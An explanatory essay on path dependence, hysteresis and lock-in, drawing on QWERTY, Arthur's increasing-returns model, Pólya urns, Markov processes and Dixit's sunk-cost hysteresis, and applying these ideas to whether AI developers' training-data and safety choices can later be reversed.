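# Path dependence and irreversibility in AI development: do past choices constrain future options?

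## What do path dependence, hysteresis and irreversibility mean?

A process is path dependent if its later outcomes depend on which earlier outcomes happened to occur. Economists took up the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain why an industry might stay with a technology that nobody would choose if they were starting over. It matters for AI because developers keep choosing what text to train on and which safety practices to adopt, and it is unclear which of those choices they can later reverse.

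A developer might remove detailed virology from its training text today because it fears someone will use the model to build a pathogen, then in two years want a model that can help with vaccines. Putting the text back and training a little longer may be enough. But virology added late may never work as well as early exposure would have, or the developer may have to train a new model from scratch, which would cost more than the vaccine work could ever earn. The developer is stuck in both of the last two cases, but for different reasons and with different ways out.

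It matters when the developer removed the text, because developers build a language model in stages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs bulk text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected data, such as mathematics or long documents. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using sample answers and scores on the model's own attempts. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can resume training. The virology filter is a form of data curation (deciding what a model trains on by filtering, adding or reweighting text), and it acts before pretraining starts. A developer that changes its mind can add the text at a later stage, go back to an earlier checkpoint,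 or begin a new pretraining run, roughly in order of increasing expense.

### Four terms that come apart

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. Lock-in is a large and lasting reduction in the set of outcomes that remain likely. A choice is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would involve a cost or delay that nobody would accept. Path dependence, hysteresis, lock-in and irreversibility often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

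Path dependence can occur without lock-in. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) borrows an example from Andrew Abbott in which a group that organises 40% of its potential members is in quite a different position if it used to organise all of them than if it used to organise 10%. The past may even matter by provoking a reaction in the opposite direction.

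Lock-in can also occur without path dependence. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, analysed a market in which all buyers share the same preference and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Every buyer chooses the technology they all preferred at the start, and nobody adopts its rival, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. But if an equally good model was already free to download, the release hardly changes what could happen next.

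A suntan is an example of hysteresis because it outlasts the holiday that caused it but fades by winter. On a loose reading, it is also path dependence for as long as it lasts, since skin colour in September depends on what happened in August. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, used "path dependence" more strictly, for processes that never stop depending on their history, which excludes the suntan. The opposite is an ergodic process, whose long-run behaviour is the same whatever its starting point. Margaret Levi, whom Pierson quotes, limited the term to cases that are very hard to reverse, which builds near-irreversibility into the definition. The loose reading suits AI better, because an effect that fades after five years still matters a lot to someone who wants a different model in two. But on that reading, anyone who claims path dependence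 has to say how long it lasts.

### A keyboard and a random walk

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early machine to stop its typebars jamming, and how the arms maker Remington took on its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY too.

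On David's account, touch typing had intervened, and it had used Remington's layout since its beginnings in the late 1880s. An office that bought a QWERTY machine could hire trained typists, and a typist who learned QWERTY could expect to find a machine. Each choice of QWERTY therefore made the next one more likely. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Meanwhile, retraining a typist was becoming more expensive and changing a machine's keyboard was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' existing skills. The layout stayed even though jams were no longer a reason for it. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system.

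W. Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics of path dependence in a paper published in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in which a buyer's favourite is initially worth 10, the other technology is worth 8, and each technology gains 1 in value for every ten adoptions. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even buyers who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on.

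Let *d* be A's lead, let *b* and *a* be what B's supporters initially get from B and from A, and let *s* be the gain per adoption. A passes the point of no return when *d* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*, which here is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20, and B has a matching point on the other side. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, describes the lead as a random walk between two absorbing states, which a process never leaves once it has entered them. The walk is certain to end in one of the two, with even odds from a level start. This is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state (here, the current lead), but it is still path dependent.

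Neither ending is worse overall in that version, since half the buyers would have liked each. Arthur's second example, which Puffert also reproduces, has one kind of buyer and a worse ending:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

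The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. So does the next, and so does everyone after that. If each column stands for ten buyers, a hundred of them collect 1,450 from A, where B would have brought them 1,750. Every buyer chose sensibly given the offer in front of them. (This one is lock-in without an accident: with identical buyers, the order of arrival changes nothing.)

The evidence that QWERTY left the market stuck with a worse keyboard is weak. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and the ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert, who had been David's research assistant on the 1985 article, grants that the experiments behind David's claim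 were dubious, and reports that the studies David's opponents cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. He adds that these opponents never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, through outside typing schools that taught only that layout. Whether history decided the winner is therefore still open.

Laboratory evidence also leans against the view that people get stuck with inferior products. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 to see how often this happens and found no case of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

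### When is a bad outcome a failure?

Liebowitz and Margolis had a broader complaint than the keyboard. In Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the two economists split path dependence into three degrees, with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats as their illustration. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the dependence is first-degree: history picked the winner and nobody lost by it. If Beta later proved better, but nobody could have known that while VHS was winning, it is second-degree. People may regret the result, but they had no better choice to make on what they knew. Third-degree path dependence requires that a better outcome was known and feasible, then or now, and that people failed to take it. (Their own history of the case has VHS winning on merit, because its larger cassette recorded for longer.)

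They count only the third degree as a failure, and they think it is rare. In Arthur's second example, A's victory is a known mistake only if somebody knows that B is better. But anyone who knows that can make money from it. An owner of B could sell below cost to early buyers and recover the loss from later ones. The bad outcome survives only in the narrow case where the people who know can't profit from their knowledge and buyers look no further than their own next payoff.

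David replied that the three degrees grade where a process ends up, while path dependence, as he defines it, describes how the process moves. A first-degree or second-degree label does not separate processes that depend on their history from processes that do not. He also found the third degree close to incoherent, because if everyone would gain from a move after paying every cost of organising it, it is unclear what keeps them from making it. When the move costs too much to be worth making, he objected to dismissing the matter as efficient, because the path may have created a cost that people could have avoided at the start.

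That last point is his strongest, but it only partly succeeds. Liebowitz and Margolis do allow a third-degree failure where the better option existed only in the past, provided that somebody knew of it then. The remaining disagreement is mostly about foresight. Puffert observes that the cases that interest path-dependence theorists typically involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, and that this is especially common with new and unproven techniques. AI development involves many such techniques. A developer that filters virology out of its training data, with no way to learn what the drawbacks will be, is at worst in the second degree, where Liebowitz and Margolis see nothing to correct, but it could still be badly stuck.

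Lock-in is more useful as a neutral word. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, confine it to outcomes where people know of a better alternative and could switch to it without high costs. David and Arthur mean only that a system has entered a region, possibly a good one, that it cannot leave without an outside push. By their definition, a safety practice that no developer can drop would be locked in, and many people would welcome that.

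### Two routes from the past

The past can affect the filtering developer in two ways. One is a causal chain, in which the choice leaves a trace that has effects later. The trace may be in the weights, in a dataset that the filtered model helped to write, or in people. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that shared experience forms the expectations by which people coordinate without central direction, and that the information channels and codes inside an organisation resemble durable equipment. If a laboratory's staff have all learned to leave virology out, that habit is a trace of this kind, and restoring an old checkpoint does not remove it.

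The other route is economic hysteresis, in which the reason for a choice has gone but reversing the choice does not pay. According to the notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, staying with the old technology is an equilibrium unless the discounted gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose that a new pretraining run costs $100 million and that the vaccine-capable model would earn $60 million more than the present one. The developer keeps its filtered model, even though it would not apply the filter if it were starting today.

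Railway gauge is a long-lasting example of path dependence. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, as Puffert recounts. It has survived even though none of the original nineteenth-century equipment remains in use, because new wheels have to fit existing track, new track has to fit existing wheels, and railway companies want to connect with neighbouring lines.

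The two routes often occur together. A typist's trained fingers were a trace of the early choice of QWERTY, and they also made switching expensive. One way to tell the routes apart is to imagine giving the developer a free training run. If that is enough to undo the old choice, the obstacle was the price, and a subsidy or cheaper computing would have removed it. If the new model still reflects the old choice, perhaps because the staff rebuild the same filter out of habit, then money was not the problem and somebody has to find the trace.

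### Three questions for the evidence

Anyone who claims that a past AI choice constrains the future therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Nobody can rerun the 1890s with typing schools that teach another layout, which is largely why the QWERTY argument has lasted so long. With AI models, the comparison is possible in principle because a developer can train two that differ only in the filter.

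To test whether the difference survives when the developer reverses the choice, the filtered model can be trained on the virology data that was removed, then compared with a model that had the data all along. A gap between the filtered and unfiltered models before that step shows only that the filter worked.

Undoing a past choice may take money, computing or time, and how much depends on how completely it has to be undone. For QWERTY, the estimates range from ten days' work to retraining typists at a cost that would never be recovered. The difficulty of undoing an effect does not by itself show how much the effect matters. One filter may change a model a great deal, yet the change disappears after a week of further training. Another may have a slight effect that only a whole new pretraining run would remove, in which case it may be sensible to leave it alone.

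## If only the present state matters, can the past still constrain the future?

In Arthur's model, each new buyer cares about the size of technology A's lead, not how A got it, yet the market ends up stuck with one technology. The past constrains the future because it determined the present state. Similarly, a gambler's chance of going broke tonight depends only on how much money they have, but they have little because of last week's losses.

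Write *X*ₜ for the state at time *t*. A process has the Markov property if, for every possible next state *x*,

P(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *x* | *X*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁, …, *X*₀) = P(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *x* | *X*ₜ).

The left side is the probability of *x* given the whole history, and the right side is the probability given only the present state. When the two are always equal, knowing the history does not improve a prediction of *x* made from the present state. The equation does not determine whether a different history would have led to a different present.

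### This year's outcome and the long run

People who say that history matters often confuse two claims. Scott Page, a political scientist who studies complex systems, separates them in *Path Dependence* (2006). He calls a process outcome dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened earlier, or simply on the date. He calls it equilibrium dependent if the past also affects the long-run distribution, meaning how often each outcome occurs once the process has run for a very long time.

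Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the other way round. Page's example is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office without real competition. Who held a seat next depended on who had just held it, but over time each man held it about as often as the others. An earlier draft of the essay, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005), points out that the available evidence often shows only that one event depended on another, while the people who cite it usually mean that the long run would have been different.

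Page also asks whether the order of past events matters, or only how many there were of each kind. If jurors announce their votes one at a time, the vote of a juror swayed by the number of guilty votes so far depends on the totals, while the vote of a juror who gives extra weight to whoever spoke first depends on the order. Page reserves "path dependence" for cases where order can matter, and calls dependence on totals alone "phat dependence", an anagram of "path". Both are path dependence under the usual, broader definition.

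### Drawing balls from an urn

The standard model of path dependence is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The model does not depend on the order of the draws.

The chance of drawing maroon, maroon, brown is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of maroon, brown, maroon is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so is the chance of brown, maroon, maroon. After any of these sequences, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown, so the next ball is maroon with probability 3/5, whatever the order of the earlier draws.

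According to *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021), if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* maroon has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences with *k* maroon draws gives 1/(*n* + 1), so every total from 0 to *n* is equally likely. After three draws, for example, the chances of having drawn zero, one, two or three maroon balls are 1/4 each. In the long run the urn settles on some share of maroon, and according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024), in *Path Dependence*, simulated 500 urns for 200 draws each, the colour that ended up ahead had about 75% of the balls on average, as an even spread would predict.

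The Pólya urn is a Markov process with the two counts as its state, yet its long-run share still depends on the draws. Each draw adds one ball to the final count, whenever it happens, but early draws have the most influence because they also change the odds on nearly all the others. The expected long-run share always equals the current share, a property that *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* uses to explain why the limit is random. Fixing the first draw therefore moves the expected share of maroon to 2/3 or 1/3. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, and the two possible results lead to expected shares that differ by only 1/102, or about one percentage point.

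Historical records may not be enough to identify path dependence. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* explains that draws from the urn are statistically independent once the long-run share is known. A record of these draws therefore looks exactly like a record of tosses of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. The first draw may have strongly influenced later draws, whereas the first coin toss had no influence on later tosses. Even a thousand such records would not separate the two explanations, because each sequence has the same probability under both. To distinguish them, someone has to intervene, for example by adding an extra maroon ball, and see whether later draws change.

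Page's Balancing Process changes one rule, so that whoever draws a ball adds one of the *opposite* colour. After a first maroon draw, the chance of another is only 1/3, so history affects the next outcome. But if the urn reaches 60% maroon, maroon is drawn more often than brown, so more brown balls are added and the maroon share falls. The share approaches one half from every start, so the process is outcome dependent but not equilibrium dependent.

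A little balancing is enough to erase the first ball's effect in the infinite long run, but this can take too long to matter in practice. *Friedman vs Pólya* (2025) mixes Pólya's rule with one by Bernard Friedman that also adds balls of the opposite colour. If there is any fixed chance *p* of using Friedman's rule at each draw, however small, each colour's share converges to one half. Suppose that Friedman's rule adds one ball of each colour. Each draw then closes, on average, a fraction of about 2*p*/*N* of the remaining distance to one half, where *N* is the number of balls. With *p* at 1%, the urn must grow to more than a million billion times its size to halve that distance.

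The Pólya urn is also a special case in how its outcomes are distributed. *Revised-Path Dependence* (Bednar, Page and Toole, 2012) studies processes in which a present outcome can revise an earlier one, for instance by replacing a randomly chosen past result with the current one. Apart from knife-edge cases, all the processes in its general class end with either identical outcomes or equal odds. The Pólya urn belongs to that class but does neither, since its long-run share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it must be one of the knife-edge cases. The urn shows that path dependence is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much to expect.

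Increasing returns are also an unreliable sign of path dependence. Page describes an urn with four colours, in which drawing red adds a maroon ball, drawing maroon adds a red, drawing green adds a brown, and drawing brown adds a green. Every draw makes its own colour less likely next time. But red and maroon together behave like one colour in Pólya's urn, and green and brown like the other, so the long-run split between the two pairs still depends on early draws.

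In the opposite direction, petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns a century ago, and electric cars initially outsold petrol ones. Page thinks that petrol would win almost every rerun, since most Americans lived in the countryside and nobody can carry electricity in a can. (This is a judgement about a history that happened once, but it is a plausible one.)

Page instead attributes path dependence to choices that make other choices worse. Suppose each QWERTY sale makes QWERTY more useful but doesn't change the value of the rival keyboard. If salespeople keep offering both, everyone who finds both worth the price eventually owns both, whichever they bought first. The order of sales starts to matter when people want only one typewriter, or when each QWERTY sale makes it less worthwhile to learn anything else. Limited money, time and space have the same effect. A developer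 with a fixed computing budget faces such a limit, because computing power used for mathematics is no longer available for law.

### A chain with two endings

According to David, for a Markov process like Arthur's, whose transition probabilities never change, to be path dependent, it must be able to reach at least two absorbing states, or two closed groups of states, from the same starting point. With only one absorbing state, the system ends up there whatever happens on the way, so the ending is irreversible but not path dependent. His later chapter, *Path dependence in economic processes* (2009), adds that the ending may be predictable even if nobody can predict the small events that select it.

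Suppose AI developers have no common format for documenting their training data, and formats A and B are competing. Each year the question is open, there is a 0.7 chance that it stays open, a 0.2 chance that the industry settles on A and a 0.1 chance that it settles on B. Once the industry settles, it never switches. Let *h* be the probability that A eventually wins. A can win this year, or the question can stay open and leave A with the same chance as before, so *h* = 0.2 + 0.7*h*, which gives *h* = 2/3.

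Suppose a popular software tool happens to support only B in the first year, which swaps the last two figures for that year alone. A's chance of winning becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.57. Although the tool supports both formats from the second year on, A's chance, as calculated at the start, remains ten percentage points lower.

All of that effect comes from histories in which the industry settles in the first year. If the industry hasn't settled by then, A's chance returns to 2/3 and the accident no longer has any effect. The same accident in year five would lower A's chance by only 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or 2.4 percentage points, because the industry has a 76% chance of having already settled. The accident doesn't decide the winner in either year. Page warns against confusing this sort of early influence with chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start leads a deterministic system down a completely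 different course.

The result changes if the industry can switch after it has settled. Suppose it then has a 5% chance each year of switching, whether from A to B or from B to A. The accident still opens a gap of ten points in the first year, but switching in both directions then multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9 each year. The gap halves in log 0.5/log 0.9, or about 6.6 years. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, in the probability that the industry is using A at the end of a given year.

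| Yearly chance of switching | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 10 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With any switching at all, A's original two-to-one advantage also disappears eventually, and the industry spends half its time on each format. David's strict definition therefore puts the first row of the table on one side, as path dependent, and the other two on the opposite side, as ergodic. But someone planning ten years ahead would barely notice the difference between no switching and 0.5%, whereas the difference between 0.5% and 5% is large. The rate of switching matters more to them than whether it is exactly zero. (It is also what matters to the claim that the effects of present choices wash out over centuries.)

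Page thinks historians and social scientists neglect the general result behind this example, the Ergodic Theorem. A Markov process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts if it has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. So anyone who claims that a past choice constrains the long run has to say which condition fails. In AI development, the assumption of unchanging rules looks weakest, because each new technique changes what developers can do next and what it costs them. Page also accepts that a process with very many states may take so long to reach its long-run distribution that the prediction becomes meaningless.

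### What belongs in the state?

Two situations can look the same and still have different futures. Page's Forgetting Process is an urn in which each added ball stays for a fixed number of draws and is then removed. Suppose that number is two, and two urns each start with one maroon ball and one brown ball. The last two draws were maroon then brown in the first urn, and brown then maroon in the second. Both urns now hold two maroon and two brown balls, so the next draw from either urn is equally likely to be either colour.

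Suppose the next ball drawn from each urn is maroon. Each urn gains a maroon ball and loses its oldest added ball, which is maroon in one urn and brown in the other. The urn that lost a maroon ball now has two balls of each colour, so the chance of drawing maroon again is 1/2. The urn that lost a brown ball has three maroon and one brown, so the chance is 3/4.

The process is not Markov if the state is only the counts, because urns with equal counts had different prospects, but it becomes Markov once the state includes the last two draws in order. Adding history to the state until the rest of the history no longer helps predict the future is called state augmentation.

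State augmentation always works, because the state can be defined as the entire history if necessary. As Page says, that makes every process state dependent in a trivial sense. Defining the state this way is also useless for prediction, because the history gets longer every period and no state ever recurs. Page excludes this case by requiring a fixed and finite set of states. Even then, augmentation can require a very large number of states. If added balls stay in the urn for fifty draws, the observer has to distinguish 2⁵⁰ recent histories.

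Sometimes the present state contains a full record of the past. In another of Page's urns, the first draw adds one ball of the colour that came up, the second adds two, the third adds four, and so on. After maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown, the urn holds 14 maroon balls and 19 brown, and no other sequence produces those numbers. The order of the draws affects everything that follows, but an observer can work it out by counting the balls, without a separate record of the draws. We can therefore learn little about whether the past matters from whether an analysis is Markovian, and the dispute is over what the state has to contain.

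In *Hysteresis* (1992), the economist Alan Isaac similarly argues that the past can influence the present only through traces it has left there, since an event cannot affect next year without affecting every moment in between. A complete description of the present would therefore be enough for prediction, but people often can't obtain one. A researcher studying wages, for example, cannot observe every worker's present skills and expectations, so they might use past unemployment figures instead. Isaac uses Jon Elster's term "epistemological hysteresis" for cases like this, where any practical description of a system has to include its past. He rules out "ontological hysteresis", in which the past would affect a later time without affecting the time in between.

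He also saw that state augmentation can merely rename the history. Elster had considered a theory in which a society's institutions depend on its economy and on its earlier institutions. A theorist could easily rename the influence of the earlier institutions "culture" and say that institutions depend only on the present economy and present culture. Isaac objects that this gets rid of the history only if people now understand institutions better without it. That seems right, and it suggests that, in practice, an addition to the state explains something if somebody can measure or change it without going back to the history it replaced.

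### The state of a training run

A training run can meet that standard unusually well, because its state consists largely of numbers on a computer. In the simplest method, plain gradient descent, the next weights are

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − αₜ∇*L*(*w*ₜ),

where *L* measures the model's error, the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and αₜ is the size of the step. *SGD with memory* (2024) calls this the memory-0 case, since the method carries nothing forward except the weights. Even here the weights are not quite the whole state. The step size may change during the run, so the state has to include the number of steps so far. When the run uses a fresh batch of text at each step, it also has to include the text that remains and the order in which it will arrive.

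Many widely used methods add momentum, a running average of past gradients. One common form is *v*ₜ = β*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the latest gradient and β is a number just below 1. The method uses *v*ₜ to update the weights. Two runs with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps, so the weights alone no longer give a Markov process. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) describes such updates as depending on the whole history of earlier weights, but in practice this dependence usually comes through a few running averages. Adding those averages to the state restores the Markov property. A developer that saves the weights without the averages can still resume training, but the run will differ slightly.

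A gradient's contribution to the momentum average is multiplied by β at each step, so it halves in log 0.5/log β steps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives about 69 steps for β = 0.99, and the formula gives about 7 for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. These figures apply only to the average. The gradient also changed the weights, and later training may undo that change quickly, slowly or never, so a short half-life for momentum is not evidence that a model loses the effects of early data.

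Take two models that both answer 80% of the questions on a biology test. One had virology in its data from the beginning, while the other started with filtered data and got the virology in a late addition. Someone who takes the test score as the state will expect the two to develop alike. But a score is a single number that summarises an enormous set of weights, and models with equal scores may respond differently to the same further training, just as the urns with equal counts did. (Only experiments can show whether real models keep such traces of training order.)

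If the two models had identical weights, on the other hand, they would give the same answers with the same probabilities, whatever their developers had done earlier. Given the same running averages, step count and remaining data, they would also respond the same way to further training. In that sense the weights contain everything about the past that can still affect how the model behaves. But someone who cannot tell from the weights how a model will respond to new data may still make a good guess from a list of what it trained on. The list plays the same role as the old unemployment figures in Isaac's example. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a model's data history, even though that history acts only through the weights.

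The relevant facts also depend on the question. The weights and the prompt may be enough to predict a model's answers. Predicting whether a developer will apply the virology filter to its next model requires facts about the developer's staff, stored datasets, budget and any promises it has made.

A Markovian analysis correctly implies that an old choice can constrain a developer only through something that exists now, and anyone who claims such a constraint should be able to identify that thing. If the developer could change every relevant part of the present to what it would have been without the choice, the choice would have no further effect.

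Such an analysis goes wrong when its state leaves out a trace that matters, and it can then make the past look harmless. One way to check is to compare cases that match on everything in the supposed state but have different histories. If they develop differently, something is missing from the state, although the comparison alone does not show what. With a training run, people can look for the missing part by changing one component at a time. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* suggests resetting or freezing the running averages for 70 to 140 steps when β is 0.99, which should expose the effect of momentum without disturbing the rest of the run for long. Nobody can do this with a laboratory's staff, so anyone who wants to know their habits has to look at what they did before.

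## How does economic hysteresis work, and does the AI industry show it?

Two firms facing the same prices and available technology may sensibly make different decisions because only one of them has already paid to switch. A Markovian analysis counts what a firm has already paid for as part of its present state. The economist Avinash Dixit calculated how much the two firms' decisions can differ.

### Dixit's model of entry and exit

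Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that pays a one-off sunk cost *k* to enter a market, which it cannot recover by leaving. While active, the firm receives a price *P* and pays a running cost *w* each year. Leaving costs *l*, and the firm discounts the future at a rate *r*.

Suppose first that *P* never changes. An active firm earns *P* − *w* every year, which is worth (*P* − *w*)/*r* today. A firm should therefore enter if this value is more than the entry cost *k*, which means *P* > *w* + *rk*. An active firm should leave only if the present value of its future losses is more than the exit cost *l*, which means *P* < *w* − *rl*. If the price is between these two thresholds, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing.

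Suppose a developer could adapt its training code to run on a second supplier's chips. The work costs $4 million (*k* = 4), maintaining the extra code costs $1 million a year (*w* = 1), dropping it is free (*l* = 0), and *r* is 10%. The "price" is what the developer saves each year by having access to the second supplier. The developer should adapt its code if that saving exceeds $1.4 million (1 + 0.1 × 4), and drop the second supplier if the saving falls below $1 million.

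At a yearly saving of 1.2, a developer that has already moved is 0.2 better off each year, so it stays. One that hasn't moved would gain the same 0.2 a year, which is worth 2 today, but it would have to pay 4 to move. If the first developer moved when the saving was 1.5, its move has outlasted the saving that justified it. This is hysteresis, and it can happen without either developer making a mistake.

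Uncertainty makes both firms more reluctant to change. Suppose the saving is 1.5 this year, and next year it will move permanently to either 2.1 or 0.9, with equal odds. Moving now costs 4 and brings in 0.5 in the first year, followed by an even chance of 1.1 a year for ever, which would then be worth 11. In today's money, moving now is worth −4 + (0.5 + 5.5)/1.1, or about 1.5. A developer that waits a year pays the 4 only if the saving rises, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (11 − 4)/1.1, or about 3.2. It should therefore wait, even though this year's saving of 1.5 is above the threshold of 1.4.

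A developer that has already moved faces a similar calculation about leaving. If the saving is 0.9 and will soon become 1.5 or 0.3, the developer should accept a loss of 0.1 this year, because if it left and the saving recovered, it would have to pay the 4 again to return.

Dixit's full model lets the price move randomly all the time, and treats an idle firm and an active firm as options on each other. Suppose the saving has no trend and a yearly volatility of 10%, meaning that it typically changes by about a tenth in a year. In the chip example, a developer that has not moved is then worth *V*₀ = *BP*⁵, and one that has moved is worth *V*₁ = 10*P* − 10 + *A*/*P*⁴. The term 10*P* − 10 is the value of keeping the second supplier forever, *BP*⁵ is the value of being free to move later, and *A*/*P*⁴ is the value of being free to leave.

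*V*₁ − *V*₀ must equal 4, the cost of moving, at the saving that triggers a move. *V*₁ must equal *V*₀ at the saving that triggers an exit. The slopes of *V*₁ and *V*₀ must also match at both points, or the developer could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. These four equations determine *A*, *B* and the two triggers. The table gives the triggers for the example and for a version in which moving costs a tenth as much.

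| Yearly volatility | Move above (*k* = 4) | Leave below (*k* = 4) | Move above (*k* = 0.4) | Leave below (*k* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.73 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 2.06 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

Without uncertainty, cutting the sunk cost to a tenth also cuts the band between the triggers to a tenth. At 10% volatility, the same cut shrinks the band only to about a third, from 0.92 to 0.31. Dixit likewise found that hysteresis is significant even with small sunk costs.

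Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms wait to invest until prices are well above their long-run average cost, and keep operating at a loss for long periods. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) showed that, for a broad class of price processes, higher sunk costs tend to widen the band, but the effect of volatility depends on the price process. Well-entrenched firms are also more likely to leave when shocks are persistent, which makes sense because they have less reason to wait for conditions to improve.

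### Unemployment that outlasts its cause

In the chip example, the cost of moving is the same whatever the developer did before. Hysteresis can also arise when a temporary shock changes who makes the next decision or what people can do.

Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, wanted to explain why European unemployment had stayed so high. British unemployment peaked at 3.3% between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was about 12%. Oil prices, slower productivity growth and tight budgets could explain why it rose, but not why it stayed high for a decade or more. According to the standard theory, unemployment that far above its natural rate should have made inflation fall quickly, but inflation was barely falling. The natural rate seemed to have followed actual unemployment upwards. They cite an estimate that the unemployment rate consistent with steady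 inflation in Britain rose from 2.4% in the late 1960s to 9.2% in the early 1980s.

Their preferred explanation is that people with jobs ("insiders") bargain over wages, while people without jobs have no say. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and a bad year forces it to lay off 10. If those 10 still had a say in the next wage bargain, the group would accept a wage low enough to get all 100 back to work. If they lose their say, the remaining 90 can ask for a higher wage that protects only their own jobs, and the firm has no reason to rehire.

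In their model, *n*ₜ is employment in year *t* (in logarithms) and *e*ₜ is that year's unpredictable shock to the demand for labour. If the original members keep their say for ever, employment is

*n*ₜ = *n*₀ + *d* + *e*ₜ,

where *n*₀ is the original membership and *d* is a constant that depends on how much workers value job security compared with pay. A bad year has no effect on the next one. If only current workers have a say, then *n*ₜ₋₁ takes the place of *n*₀ (and *d* takes a different value), so employment follows a random walk. Each shock is then permanent unless another happens to cancel it. Blanchard and Summers call this case extreme. Workers may keep their say for some time after a layoff, and if insiders care enough about security, they will set a wage at which the firm usually hires outsiders.

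Lost skills are another possible cause. People who are out of work for years fall out of practice or give up looking, and some retire early. Blanchard and Summers's *Hysteresis in Unemployment* describes a related theory in which the long-term unemployed hold wages down much less than people who have just lost their jobs. Temporary events can also have lasting good effects on skills. In 1950, American women old enough to have worked during the war were more likely to be in the labour force than pre-war trends predicted, while those who had been too young were less likely than predicted.

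Blanchard and Summers doubt that lost skills are enough to explain Europe's unemployment. They question why a temporary downturn would lead anyone to choose early retirement if it is permanent. They also doubt that a shortage of factories and machines explains the unemployment, because investment collapsed in the 1930s but employment recovered rapidly once countries began to rearm. They attribute the American recovery of 1939 and 1940 mostly to higher demand, which shows that a large enough rise in demand can end unemployment that has lasted a decade.

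### What these models need

Hysteresis in Dixit's model depends on sunk costs. If the developer could get its $4 million back whenever it left, it would only need to compare this year's saving with this year's costs, and its past choices would not affect the decision.

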